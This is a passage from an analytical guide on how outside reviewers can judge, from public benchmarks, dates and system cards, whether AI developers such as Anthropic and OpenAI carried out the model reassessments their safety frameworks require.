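The Midas Project's point about timing is stronger than its point about benchmark results. If a developer can decide what its framework means in the system card for the release being assessed, outsiders cannot know beforehand what the framework requires. Success at long tasks in a test does not establish that a model could operate independently for long periods in the real world. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, noted that SB 53 leaves companies free to change their plans. OpenAI could have amended its framework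 first, then published the change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

The same dispute could arise over a reassessment trigger. A developer accused of skipping tests could argue that its update was not "unexpectedly significant" or "material". SB 53's good-faith exception, as worded, covers statements about compliance but not the duty to comply, so an honest misreading would not necessarily excuse a missing test.

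Nolan reported on 10 February that California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The lack of a public case therefore would not mean that the office had examined the complaint and rejected it.

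## Estimating from public data whether a capability trigger was crossed

Earlier frameworks used growth in effective compute to decide when to retest a model. OpenAI set the threshold at 2x and Anthropic at 4x, while Google DeepMind aimed for 6x. Outsiders rarely see developers' own measurements of this growth, so a reviewer has to estimate it from benchmark scores. These estimates are also useful evidence under the newer, vaguer triggers.

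### From benchmark scores to a multiple

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) defines a K-fold gain as an improvement in a pretrained model's performance on relevant tasks equal to what the baseline model would gain from K times the training compute. The reviewer therefore measures the gain along the baseline's scaling curve, even if the new model's training method would have produced a steeper one.

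The measurement was an open research question even for Anthropic. Outsiders can test only finished products, so their estimates also include gains from post-training, which Anthropic left to its six-month limit. An outside estimate has five steps:

1. Choose the baseline model, ignoring any updates released since its full assessment.
2. Collect scores for both models on the same benchmarks, preferably from one tester who used the same prompts, tools and thinking time for both.
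3. Find several models that one developer trained by the same method with different amounts of compute. Plot their scores against the logarithm of training compute and fit a straight line. Its slope is the number of points gained per tenfold increase in compute.
4. Convert the gap between the two models into a multiple: K = 10^(gap / slope).
5. Repeat the conversion with the highest and lowest plausible values of the gap and the slope, and compare the whole range with the trigger.

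In an example with invented numbers, an index rises by 5 points for every tenfold increase in effective compute, and an update scores 3 points above its baseline. The estimated gain in effective compute is 10^(3/5), or about 4x. If the 3-point gap could be off by one point either way, the gain lies between 10^(2/5), about 2.5x, and 10^(4/5), about 6.3x. The reviewer can't tell whether the update crossed a 4x threshold, but can be fairly confident that it crossed a 2x threshold.

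On this index, 4x corresponds to a gap of 3 points. With an error of one point either way, a reviewer needs a gap of more than 4 points to conclude an update crossed the trigger, and less than 2 to conclude it did not. The slope may also be wrong. If it could be anything from 4 to 6 points, the range in the example widens to between 2.2x and 10x.

### How long a gain takes

Growth rates give a rough idea of what to expect before the reviewer looks at any scores. If effective compute grows g-fold a year, it grows by g^(t/12) in t months. Setting this equal to K and solving for t gives:

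t = 12 × ln K / ln g

A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives an example. If a developer uses 3x as much compute each year and its algorithms become 3x as efficient, effective compute grows 9x a year. At that rate, a 4x gain takes 12 × ln 4 / ln 9, or 7.6 months. Doubling the rate of progress fits two years' growth into one, so effective compute grows 9 × 9 = 81x a year and any given gain takes half as long. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, so the faster rate is plausible.

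Measured rates are much less certain than this arithmetic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts growth in training compute at about 5x a year for the most compute-intensive models. Better algorithms and data raise capabilities further. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about 6 each year. Its results range from a factor of 1, which means no progress, to 50, depending on the models used for calibration.

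In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho collected several such estimates, with central figures from 3x to 20x a year. His own best guess, including post-training, was 10x, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2x and 50x. A 4x gain takes two years at 2x a year and about four months at 50x.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* has a higher figure because it tracks the model that reached a given capability level with the least training compute. That model may have learned from a stronger model's answers, and the figure excludes the compute used for the stronger model. The 60× rate therefore describes how quickly trailing developers can catch up and is a poor guide to how fast a leading developer improves its best model.

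Post-training is the hardest part to measure, because companies publish little about the compute they spend on it. The only annual rate in Ho's collection is 3x, which Anthropic called an informal estimate and did not explain. Individual improvements can be much larger, such as the roughly 10x gain from early reasoning models.

The efficiency gain from a new method can also depend on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared transformers, the design behind current language models, with LSTMs, an older design. Transformers were 6.3x as efficient in runs of 10^15 operations and 26x as efficient in runs thirty times larger. A gain measured on small models may therefore be wrong for a frontier model.

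| Growth in effective compute per year | Where the rate comes from | Months to gain 2x | Months to gain 4x | Months to gain 6x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | Anthropic's informal estimate for post-training | 7.6 | 15.1 | 19.6 |
| 9x | Anthropic's illustration | 3.8 | 7.6 | 9.8 |
| 10x | Ho's best guess for algorithms and data | 3.6 | 7.2 | 9.3 |
| 30x | 5x from training compute and 6x from algorithms | 2.4 | 4.9 | 6.3 |
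| 81x | Twice the rate of progress in Anthropic's illustration | 1.9 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

The 30x rate suits a new model with a larger pretraining run. A point release that keeps the same pretrained model gains little from the growth in compute, so the 3x and 10x rates are better guides. All three rates are averages, and a single update can gain far more or far less. A reviewer who has only the dates can judge whether a 4x gain was likely, but needs scores to say more.

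### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Gains are hard to measure with individual benchmarks, because a strong model soon gets nearly everything right and two models often haven't been scored on the same tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one number per model. Its method comes from educational testing, where it is used to compare students who took different exams.

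Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. When a model's capability rises from 145 to 150, its expected score rises from 49% to 59% on WeirdML and from 48% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Because the same capability gain can produce such different score gains, a reviewer can't compare updates by the percentage points in their announcements.

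Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. It then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. Every other model gets a 90% interval, which should contain its true position relative to those two models nine times in ten. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores fall between 10% and 90%.

According to Epoch AI, the frontier on its capability index has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Epoch fits the index without assuming how capability relates to compute, so a reviewer has to calibrate the scale separately to convert points into a multiple of compute.

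### Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.1

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 and Opus 4.1 on 5 August, when its 4x trigger was in force. Suppose Opus 4 is the baseline. In Epoch AI's scores from September 2026, Opus 4.1 is 1.42 points higher (144.44 versus 143.02).

For the calibration, Ho and colleagues fitted capability against training compute within three families of Meta's Llama models. On their original scale, capability rose by an average of 0.168 units for each e-fold (about 2.7-fold) increase in compute. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 on that scale and GPT-5 scored 2.65. The two models are 20 points apart on Epoch's index, so one unit equals about 23.8 index points. A tenfold increase in compute equals 2.303 e-fold increases, so it corresponds to an average gain of 0.168 × 2.303 × 23.8, or about 9.2 index points.

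The slope varied between families. It was 6.6 points for the Llama 3.1 models alone. Epoch's newer scores suggest a higher figure for Llama 2, whose 70-billion-parameter version scores 15.2 points above the 7-billion-parameter one. Meta trained both on the same amount of text, so the larger one took about ten times the compute.

| Slope (points per tenfold increase in compute) | Gap that equals 4x | Opus 4 to Opus 4.1 (1.42 points) | Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 (5.01 points) |
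|---|---|---|---|
| 6.6 | 4.0 points | 1.6x | 5.7x |
| 9.2 | 5.5 points | 1.4x | 3.5x |
| 15.2 | 9.2 points | 1.2x | 2.1x |

The scores are also uncertain. Their 90% intervals are 140.90 to 144.49 for Opus 4 and 142.31 to 146.21 for Opus 4.1, or roughly 1.8 and 1.95 points either side. If the two errors are independent, the error in the gap is √(1.8² + 1.95²), or about 2.65 points. The 90% interval for the gap is then −1.2 to 4.1 points, which gives a multiple of 0.7x to 2.8x at the middle slope. Both scores use the same benchmarks, so they probably share some error, and the real range is probably narrower.

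Opus 4.1 therefore probably did not reach 4x. The estimate reaches 4x only if the gap is at the top of its range and the slope is the lowest of the three. Growth of 9x to 30x a year would also put the gain below 4x, at 1.6x to 2x over the 75 days between the two releases.

The individual results in Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.1* show similarly modest gains. The newer model scored 73% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, compared with 71% for the older model, and 77% compared with 76% on the science questions in GPQA Diamond. Its METR time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete at a set success rate, was 1 hour 54 minutes, up from 1 hour 40 minutes. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. By that rule, a 14% longer horizon corresponds to a gain of about one point.

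The public scores are less conclusive for Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026 under the same trigger, and don't establish whether it crossed the 4x threshold. With Opus 4.5 as the baseline, the middle slope gives a gain of 3.5x, but the range of slopes alone allows gains above and below 4x. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.6* uses a different fit of the index and gives rounded scores of 156 and 152 for the two models. A gap of 4 points would be a gain of about 2.7x.

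The index changes whenever Epoch adds new results, so a reviewer should take both scores from the same edition. Opus 4 scored about 139.9 points in an older edition. Subtracting that from the newer score for Opus 4.1 would give a gap of 4.5 points and a gain of about 3.1x, most of which would come from the rescaling.

The calibration is the weakest part of the estimate. Epoch scores the Llama models used here between 96 and 129 points, well below Opus 4, and none of them had the training in extended reasoning that newer models receive. The calculation assumes that a tenfold increase in compute adds as many points at 143 as at 110.

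*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* objects more broadly that no existing measure of AI capability has units of constant size, as degrees Celsius do. If a point represents a larger difference in capability in one part of the scale than in another, a slope measured on weak models will not transfer to strong ones. A developer can avoid much of this problem by training smaller versions of its own baseline model and measuring the slope directly. Outsiders have no equivalent method for a closed model.

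### Scores near the limits of a benchmark

A benchmark distinguishes models well only over a limited range of ability. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that varying the difficulty of the questions widens this range but makes the results less precise, because there are fewer questions at each level of difficulty.

Near the top of the range, small differences in score become large differences in estimated capability. On ARC-AGI's curve, a rise from 50% to 52% corresponds to about 0.4 index points, and a rise from 95% to 97% to about 2.5. At the middle slope for Opus, those are gains of 1.1x and 1.9x. On a 100-question test, both rises amount to two more correct answers, which a model might easily get by luck. Faulty questions add to the problem because they can keep even a perfect model from reaching 100%.

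Very low scores are just as uninformative. A model that solves none of a set of research-level problems might be very weak at mathematics or almost able to solve the easiest problem. The best evidence comes from benchmarks on which both models score in the middle, so a reviewer should discard results near either end of the scale before averaging the rest.

### Selective reporting

Developers choose which scores to announce. They may make an update look stronger by leaving out benchmarks on which it did worse, or by training with particular benchmarks in mind so that scores rise more than general ability does. A developer that wanted to stay below a trigger could instead report only the tests on which scores barely changed.

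Epoch AI reduces this bias by running some tests itself and by collecting results from independent leaderboards, which report scores whether or not they are favorable to the model. A reviewer who cannot do this can check which of the benchmarks the developer reported for the baseline are missing from the update's announcement. A benchmark may be missing because it is out of date, but if several missing benchmarks cover the same dangerous ability, the reviewer should not treat the remaining scores as a fair sample.

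### Unequal thinking time

Many models score higher when they have more time to think, so comparing scores at different thinking settings can make extra computation look like a better model. In an older edition of the index, Epoch AI scored Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 138.1 without extended thinking and 142.5 with a 32,000-token thinking budget. At the middle slope, that 4.4-point difference is equivalent to about 3x effective compute. A reviewer who compared one model without thinking to another with it could therefore find most of a 4x gain even if the developer had changed only that setting.

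The same edition allows a fairer comparison of the two Opus models. Without extended thinking, Opus 4.1 was 0.2 points ahead of Opus 4, a gain of about 1.1x. With thinking, it was 0.7 points ahead, or about 1.2x, but some of that larger gap may be due to its budget of 27,000 tokens, compared with 16,000 for Opus 4.

Equal budgets are the right choice for testing whether the model itself improved. But if an update lets users run a model for longer, an equal-budget comparison leaves out the ability they gain. The reviewer should report two estimates, one at equal budgets and one at the highest setting available for each model, and state which one fits the framework's wording.

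### Safeguards that hide ability

Outsiders test a product with its safeguards on, so when those safeguards block a question, the score is weak evidence of what the model could have answered. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how this affected Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. Its API could refuse a flagged request, and testers could then count the task as a failure or have the older Claude Opus 4.8 answer it. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models, recorded the switch to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of the tasks in its main index.

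Either choice can make the newer model look weaker than it is. The effect is probably largest in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, where safeguards are strictest and a reassessment matters most. Outside testers also could not run Claude Mythos 5, because Anthropic did not release it publicly. A reviewer should check how many answers came from the model under test, and treat an estimate with many refusals as a lower bound.

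### Dangerous gains that an average hides

Suppose virology makes up a tenth of a general index, and an update raises the virology score by 10 points and changes no other score. The index rises by one point. At 9.2 points per tenfold increase, the general gain is about 1.3x, but the gain in virology is about 12x. Anthropic's definition referred to relevant tasks, so the 12x figure could be the one that applies.

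Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, but none for biology. The model with the higher general score is not always the stronger programmer. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 points to 164 on the general index, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, but Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on software engineering.

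Cybersecurity needs particular care because the general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so it cannot directly show an advance in developing exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws). Epoch adds 34 cybersecurity benchmarks for its Cyber ECI. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* used an earlier version of that method, with about fifteen benchmarks, and concluded that Claude Mythos Preview was a major advance in exploit development.

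Epoch scales each domain index to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so the domain indices cannot show that cybersecurity has advanced faster than other areas over several years. They can still show a sudden jump by one model, which is what a reviewer of a single update needs. For biology, the reviewer has to compare individual benchmarks and accept a wider margin of error.

### Price, speed and size

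When benchmark scores are scarce, a model's price is a poor guide to its capability because prices fall for many reasons. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by about 5x to 10x a year. After allowing for competition and cheaper hardware, only about 3x a year came from more efficient algorithms. A cheap update may therefore be a small model, an efficient one, or an old one that the developer now sells for less.

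Speed has the same problem, since a developer can make a model faster without any new training, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.2.

A reviewer who looked only at training compute would have concluded that GPT-5 was weaker than GPT-4.5 and needed no new tests. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute, yet it scores 12.4 points higher on Epoch's index. That gain corresponds to about 22x in effective compute at the middle slope and more than 6x even at the highest slope.

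## Checking whether a time limit had run out

A reviewer may be able to show that too much time had passed since the last full assessment, even without knowing whether an update reached the 4x threshold. Anthropic's policy had a three-month limit from September 2023 and a six-month limit from October 2024 to February 2026. Microsoft, Naver and OpenAI also have rules with fixed intervals. Checking such a limit requires only dates, but developers seldom publish the most important one, the date the last assessment ended.

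### Building the timeline

The reviewer lists, in date order, model releases, system cards and addenda, any test dates the developer states, and changes of framework version. One document can need several entries. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card* (2024) lists addenda dated 20 June and 22 October 2024 on its front page. Dating the whole file to the original launch that March would put the tests of later models in the wrong month.

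If the developer gives no test date, the reviewer can work out the earliest and latest dates on which testing could have ended. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* says the model's training data included public web pages up to November 2024, so tests of the finished model could not have ended before then. Wu (2025), in *Claude 3.7 Sonnet*, dates the release to 24 February 2025. Anthropic tested the model before releasing it, so the assessment ended between November 2024 and late February 2025.

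The reviewer then adds the time limit to both dates. The six-month limit following the Claude 3.7 Sonnet assessment ran out sometime between early May and 24 August 2025. An update released in April was within the limit, and one released in September was outside it. The reviewer can't tell from these dates whether an update released in June was within the limit.

### When the clock starts

In version 1.0 of its policy, Anthropic promised an evaluation every three months but did not specify when the three months began. The period could start when the last assessment ended, when Anthropic published the results, or when it released the model.

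For Claude 3 Opus, these dates were months apart. Anthropic released the model on 4 March 2024 with a model card that covered catastrophic risks, so it had done at least some of the testing by then. It published a fuller report on the tests in May. A three-month limit would have run out on 4 June if counted from the release, or in August if counted from the report. Anthropic released its next model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 20 June, between those two deadlines.

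The time limit is best counted from the end of the last assessment. It is meant to ensure that developers test for improvements made since then, and these build up whether or not anyone has published the results. If the limit ran from publication, a developer could extend its own deadline by publishing late.

When the assessment date is unknown, a reviewer who wants to allege a breach should count from the release date. Developers normally finish an assessment before release, so a reassessment that is overdue counting from the release is usually also overdue counting from the assessment.

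An assessment can also be spread over months. Anthropic tested six snapshots of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at different stages of training. It ran human uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, on earlier snapshots and did not repeat them on the final version. Instead, it checked that the final version's automated test scores fell within the range of those snapshots' scores. Counting from the date of the final report would slightly overstate how recent the trials were.

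### What counts as six months' worth

The limit in version 2.0 was "six months' worth" of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods, which Anthropic measured in calendar time. But the wording describes an amount of improvement, which may not match the number of days that have passed.

Anthropic's definition covered better prompting and better software for agents as well as fine-tuning, and these can make an unchanged model more useful to an attacker. A model left untouched for six months could therefore still reach the limit, even if its developer argues that no fine-tuning has accumulated. The limit is also measured in calendar time, which suggests that it applies whether or not the model has changed.

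For a new version, the time since the last assessment can understate how much fine-tuning progress is untested. In the earlier example, the developer fully assessed Heron 4 in January and released Heron 4.1 in June. If staff ran the January assessment on a snapshot saved in November, Heron 4.1 could contain seven months of untested fine-tuning progress, although the assessment was only five months old.

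Seven months could pass between two completed assessments without a breach, because the six-month limit was not a deadline for finished results and about a month was allowed for the work. If an assessment was late, the forecast in the previous one no longer covered the model in service.

### The dispute over "routinely"

When Anthropic published version 2.0 of its policy, a critic objected to its promise to test models "routinely". Because the policy set no schedule for the preliminary check, staff could miss the six-month mark by not checking. The critic wanted Anthropic to promise a comprehensive assessment at least every six months.

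An Anthropic employee who had worked on the rewrite replied that the policy already contained that promise, and that the critic's own summary showed this. Another reader disagreed, saying that the new rule set when an assessment had to start, whereas the old one had implied a deadline for finishing it. This reader thought the change was reasonable, because nobody knows in advance how long an assessment will take, but said it meant that Anthropic could not quite claim to complete one every six months. The reader assumed that the loose wording was an accident.

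The critic accepted that Anthropic surely intended a gap of no more than six months, but still complained that vague wording makes it harder to state what a company has promised and to compare the company with its competitors.

The employee was probably right about what Anthropic intended, since Anthropic called the six months a "cadence" in the policy's changelog and wrote on its policy updates page that it was extending the "interval". The critic was right about the text, which required preliminary checks only "as needed". Anthropic had said it would aim to clarify unintended ambiguities in the next update, yet kept the same wording in version 2.2, seven months later. If an assessment was late, a reviewer could say that Anthropic had missed its stated cadence, but would have trouble proving that it had broken the policy.

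### The evaluation that finished three days late

Anthropic has reported missing its time limit once, under the three-month rule. It disclosed this on 15 October 2024, the day version 2.0 took effect, after its first review of how well it had followed the policy. Anthropic wrote that its most recent evaluations "were completed 3 days later than the 3-month interval".

Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) says that staff used the extra days to improve the evaluations and that the delay posed minimal risk. The company concluded from the review that it needed a more flexible policy and a better process for tracking compliance. It also acknowledged that the old definition of the interval had been ambiguous.

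The three-day delay was about 3% of the interval and is unlikely to have mattered. The same review found a more serious problem, weak elicitation, such as not letting the model reason step by step. Anthropic considered it unlikely that it had substantially underestimated its models. The employee who defended the new policy later said, more precisely, that the tests had significantly underestimated the models, but that the models were so far below the thresholds that better testing was unlikely to have changed the conclusion. A poor test would still have met the three-month limit if it had finished on time.

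Anthropic did not name the model involved. It may have been the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet or the upgraded version released on 22 October 2024. The disclosure says the most recent evaluations had replaced the placeholder autonomy tasks listed in version 1.0, and Anthropic did test the original model's autonomy in a new way, by having it write code, before releasing it in June. But if those tests were still the most recent in mid-October, another round should have ended by about 20 September, and Anthropic did not report missing that deadline. A round that ended in September would fit the dates better, and may have been part of the testing for the upgraded model.

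Outsiders could not have found this delay themselves. Even with the disclosure, they can tell only that the late round ended sometime within a period of several months.

### Claude releases from March 2024 to February 2025

The table applies the method to the Claude releases of this period.

| Date | Release or document | What it establishes | What an outsider has to guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic had assessed catastrophic risks | When the tests ended |
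| 20 May 2024 | Anthropic's post on the policy so far | Opus had the most recent set of evaluations | Whether a new round had begun |
| 20 June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and addendum | Anthropic last ran the full protocol on Opus, but also tested the new model | Whether the new tests met the three-month limit |
| 15 October 2024 | Version 2.0 and the compliance review | One round ended three days late | Which model it covered, and when it ended |
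| 22 October 2024 | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and addendum | Anthropic did "comprehensive testing" under the policy | When it ended, and whether it was the late round |
| 24 February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet and system card | Anthropic tested six snapshots and wrote a full Capability Report | When the final tests ended, and which trigger applied |

Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2024) stated that the company retested its most capable model every three months. If the Opus tests had ended by the release on 4 March, a new round was due no later than 4 June. Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* came out 16 days later. It says that the new model had not reached the 4x trigger and describes the pre-release tests as worthwhile even if the policy did not formally require them. It does not mention the three-month limit.

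This doesn't prove a breach, because Anthropic may have counted the Claude 3.5 Sonnet tests as the three-monthly round, or retested Opus separately without announcing it. The Sonnet tests covered weapons, cybersecurity and autonomy, so they could plausibly have served as the regular round. However, a reader who saw only the addendum would not learn that a round was due.

Whether the June tests counted as a comprehensive assessment also affects whether the next release needed one. If they did not count, and Anthropic ran no other comprehensive assessment in the meantime, Opus was still the baseline when the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out on 22 October. More than seven months had passed since the Opus release, so the new six-month limit required a comprehensive assessment even without a 4x gain. If the June tests did count, only about four months had passed since the last assessment, and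 the requirement depended on how much the model had gained.

In either case, Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* describes comprehensive testing of the upgraded model and of Claude 3.5 Haiku, from the same family. Its introduction gives no test dates. Haiku's knowledge cutoff was July 2024, so Anthropic must have finished testing that model between July and the addendum's publication in October. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* confirms that American and British government institutes tested the upgraded Sonnet before its release, but this doesn't show when Anthropic ran its own tests.

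Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out 125 days after the October release. If the six-month limit ran from that release, it had about two months left. If the October assessment had ended as early as July, the limit would have expired in January. Anthropic carried out a full assessment, so the uncertainty about the dates affects only the reason for it.

The system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet also states that the policy requires comprehensive evaluations before the release of frontier models. Version 2.0 of the policy was narrower, since it exempted a model that was not "notably more capable" than the last one assessed. A reviewer should apply the policy's text, but can cite the card as evidence of how Anthropic understood its duties at the time.

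### Strengths and weaknesses of time limits

Anyone with two reliable dates can check whether a time limit has run out, without benchmark scores or a scaling curve, and a developer cannot dispute the result by calling the update minor. Precise limits also help a company check itself. Anthropic could report being three days late because its policy set a specific time limit, whereas a company can always argue about whether a gain was "material".

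A time limit goes out of date when progress speeds up. At the growth rates discussed earlier, six months could bring a 1.7x to 9x gain in effective compute, so a limit chosen when models improved slowly may allow several times the intended gain. But a short limit can make staff rush, as Anthropic found with its three-month rule.

Developers can also time a release to fall just inside the limit. Suppose a developer follows Anthropic's version 2 rules and finished assessing Heron 4 on 10 January. If Heron 4.1 has gained less than 4x, the developer can release it on 8 July without a comprehensive assessment. The limit also covers existing models, so an assessment becomes due two days later, but the public is already using Heron 4.1 by then and may keep using it for another month while staff run the tests. Anthropic tested all the Claude models in the table before release, so there is no sign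 that it timed a release this way in that period.

The critic of version 2.0 thought that a six-month limit was acceptable in 2024, but that relying on tests up to six months old would become uncomfortable as models came closer to being dangerous. Testing the final version before every release would avoid relying on old tests. But the critic also recognized that this would delay releases, which gives developers a reason to rush the tests.

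## Reading system cards and addenda for evidence of reassessment

Dates and capability estimates help a reviewer judge whether a reassessment was due. The reviewer then has to check the system card or addendum released with the update for evidence that the developer carried one out. These documents range from a few paragraphs to hundreds of pages, and even the long ones can omit what the reviewer needs to know.

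### A reading procedure

The reviewer can work through a document in this order:

1. Find the framework version that the developer applied. When OpenAI (2025) released o3 and o4-mini on 16 April 2025, it stated in their system card that this was its first launch under version 2 of the Preparedness Framework. If a card names no version, the reviewer should use the one in force on the release date.
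2. Look for the reassessment trigger and the developer's decision about it. In June 2024, for instance, Anthropic stated that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached the 4x trigger. A figure for the gain is better still, because outsiders can compare it with their own estimate.
3. Identify the baseline model. Developers often compare an update with the previous release, which may never have had a full assessment. Even the right model name can mislead. In the o3 card, OpenAI took new comparison scores for o1 from the latest version of that model, which was not necessarily the version it had first assessed.
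4. Identify the checkpoint that the developer tested, and when.
5. For each risk area, separate new results from those the developer carried over from an earlier model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) has one set of everyday safety results for gpt-5-thinking and for gpt-5-thinking-pro, which is the same model with more computation in parallel. OpenAI called the results "strong proxies" and did not rerun the tests. That is reasonable for refusals, but it would be a weak argument for hacking skills, which tend to improve with more computation.
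6. Judge the elicitation. The reviewer should note whether the developer tested a version that rarely refuses, which tools it had and how many attempts it got. thezvi, in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, cites METR's estimate that about 70% of the failures it observed when testing o1 were probably spurious. In some of them, the model had simply failed to use its tools correctly.
7. Record the conclusion for each capability threshold, and who reached it. For o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decided that neither model reached High in any of the three areas. If the baseline already counts as High, a decision to keep treating the update as High leaves open whether it has reached Critical.

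The reviewer should save copies of the card and the framework, because developers edit them. OpenAI revised test results in its o3 card in July 2025 and added a section in April 2026. On OpenAI's safety site, the card is dated 1 March 2024, more than a year before the model came out.

Developers can also change their frameworks without clearly saying so. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive framework versions. The developers' own accounts of the revisions did not clearly identify 64% of the material changes, and did not mention 30% even in general terms. These percentages are approximate because a language model did the first round of coding and only Zhu checked it by hand. In nine cases, a developer replaced a file with changed text at the same address or under the same version label, so a version number in a system card may not be enough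 to identify the text that the developer applied.

### Grades of evidence

What the reviewer finds will usually fit one of five grades:

| What the developer published | Evidence that a reassessment was or was not required | Evidence that it took place |
|---|---|---|
| A decision about the trigger, with figures | Strong, if the figures fit public benchmarks | Some, since staff must at least have measured the gain |
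| A bare assertion | The developer's word | The developer's word |
| New results on severe risks, but no decision about the trigger | Little | Strong for the areas and checkpoint tested |
| Everyday safety results only | None | None |
| Nothing | None | None |

A developer's bare assertion that it reassessed a model has some value, especially since SB 53's ban on materially false statements about compliance took effect in January 2026, but gives outsiders no evidence to check.

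A single document can also contain evidence of different grades. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports new everyday safety results but gives no figures for its conclusion about severe risks. The reviewer should grade each risk area separately, because ten pages of refusal scores can make a one-sentence claim about cyberattacks look well supported.

### Why everyday safety results do not answer the question

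Everyday safety tests measure how a model responds to requests for prohibited content, such as hate speech or criminal advice. Some requests include a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around the model's refusals. OpenAI's usual score is the share of answers that do not break its policies. This score does not show whether a model has reached a capability threshold, which depends on what the model is able to do.

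OpenAI's tests of o3 and o4-mini illustrate the difference. The company asked long questions about the five stages of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to release. Versions that rarely refuse scored above 20% on every stage. The versions OpenAI was preparing to launch consistently refused every question about operational planning. Those refusals were useful evidence about the safeguards but did not show how well the models could plan.

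An updated model could therefore be better at planning an attack and still score higher on everyday safety tests because it refuses more often. The scores may also barely change. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI acknowledged that its recent models scored almost perfectly on its standard refusal test, so the test was no longer useful for detecting small changes.

Refusal and jailbreak results matter once a model has crossed a threshold, because the developer then needs to show that its safeguards work. If an update makes a High model easier to jailbreak, the case for releasing the update is weaker. But the developer still has to run capability tests to learn whether the updated model has reached the next level.

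### The o1 checkpoint mismatch

OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 on 5 December 2024. In the accompanying system card (OpenAI, 2024), o1 often scored lower than o1-preview, the early version from September. On SWE-bench Verified, o1 scored 40.9% and o1-preview 41.3%. On MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, o1-preview won at least a bronze medal in 37% of the competitions when given ten attempts at each. The figure for o1 was 27% before safety training and 24% after.

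One reader, Dylan Patel, concluded that OpenAI had made the model worse, and guessed that it had compressed the model too much or cut its thinking time. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon replied that the company had run these tests on an earlier checkpoint that was worse at following instructions. He said the released model was better than o1-preview "in every meaningful way", and that he wasn't sure why OpenAI hadn't explained this more clearly. On 11 December thezvi asked OpenAI which results described the released model, and had received no substantive answer two days later.

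OpenAI added an explanation to the card on 19 December. It had run the everyday safety tests on the released version, o1-dec5-release, but the Preparedness Framework tests and the outside experts' attempts to misuse the model had used an earlier version, o1-near-final-checkpoint. According to OpenAI, the two versions shared a base model and differed only by incremental post-training, which had improved how well o1 followed instructions and formats. The company had decided that the earlier results still applied.

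This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Many capability tests partly measure whether a model follows instructions and formats, since a model that can fix a software bug still fails if it submits the fix in the wrong form. Roon gave this weakness as a reason for the low scores, while OpenAI treated the same difference as too small to affect its risk ratings. Both could be right if o1 was far below the next risk level. That is easier to believe for autonomy, which OpenAI rated Low, than for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which it rated Medium, the highest rating after safeguards at which its framework allowed release. Rerunning a few automated tests on the released version would have shown how much the scores had changed.

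The card soon went out of date again. On 17 December, OpenAI launched an improved o1, the third version users had received within two weeks. OpenAI stated in a footnote that the card did not cover this version, and the card contains no test results for it.

A few weeks later, OpenAI handled the same problem better. Its *o3-mini system card* says that OpenAI used a near-final checkpoint for the red teaming (attempts at misuse) and for two persuasion tests with human participants, and the launched version for all other tests. Some mismatch is hard to avoid when tests with people take weeks and training continues in the meantime, but readers can allow for it if they know which results come from the older checkpoint.

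Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7 has a subtler form of the problem. Anthropic says it tested the final snapshot, but Abraham and Bucknall point out that some of the dangerous-capability figures are the highest scores from several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards. Using the highest score is a cautious way to judge risk but a poor way to measure an update's gain, because the highest of six scores tends to exceed the highest of two even if the model has not improved.

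### Studies that score these documents

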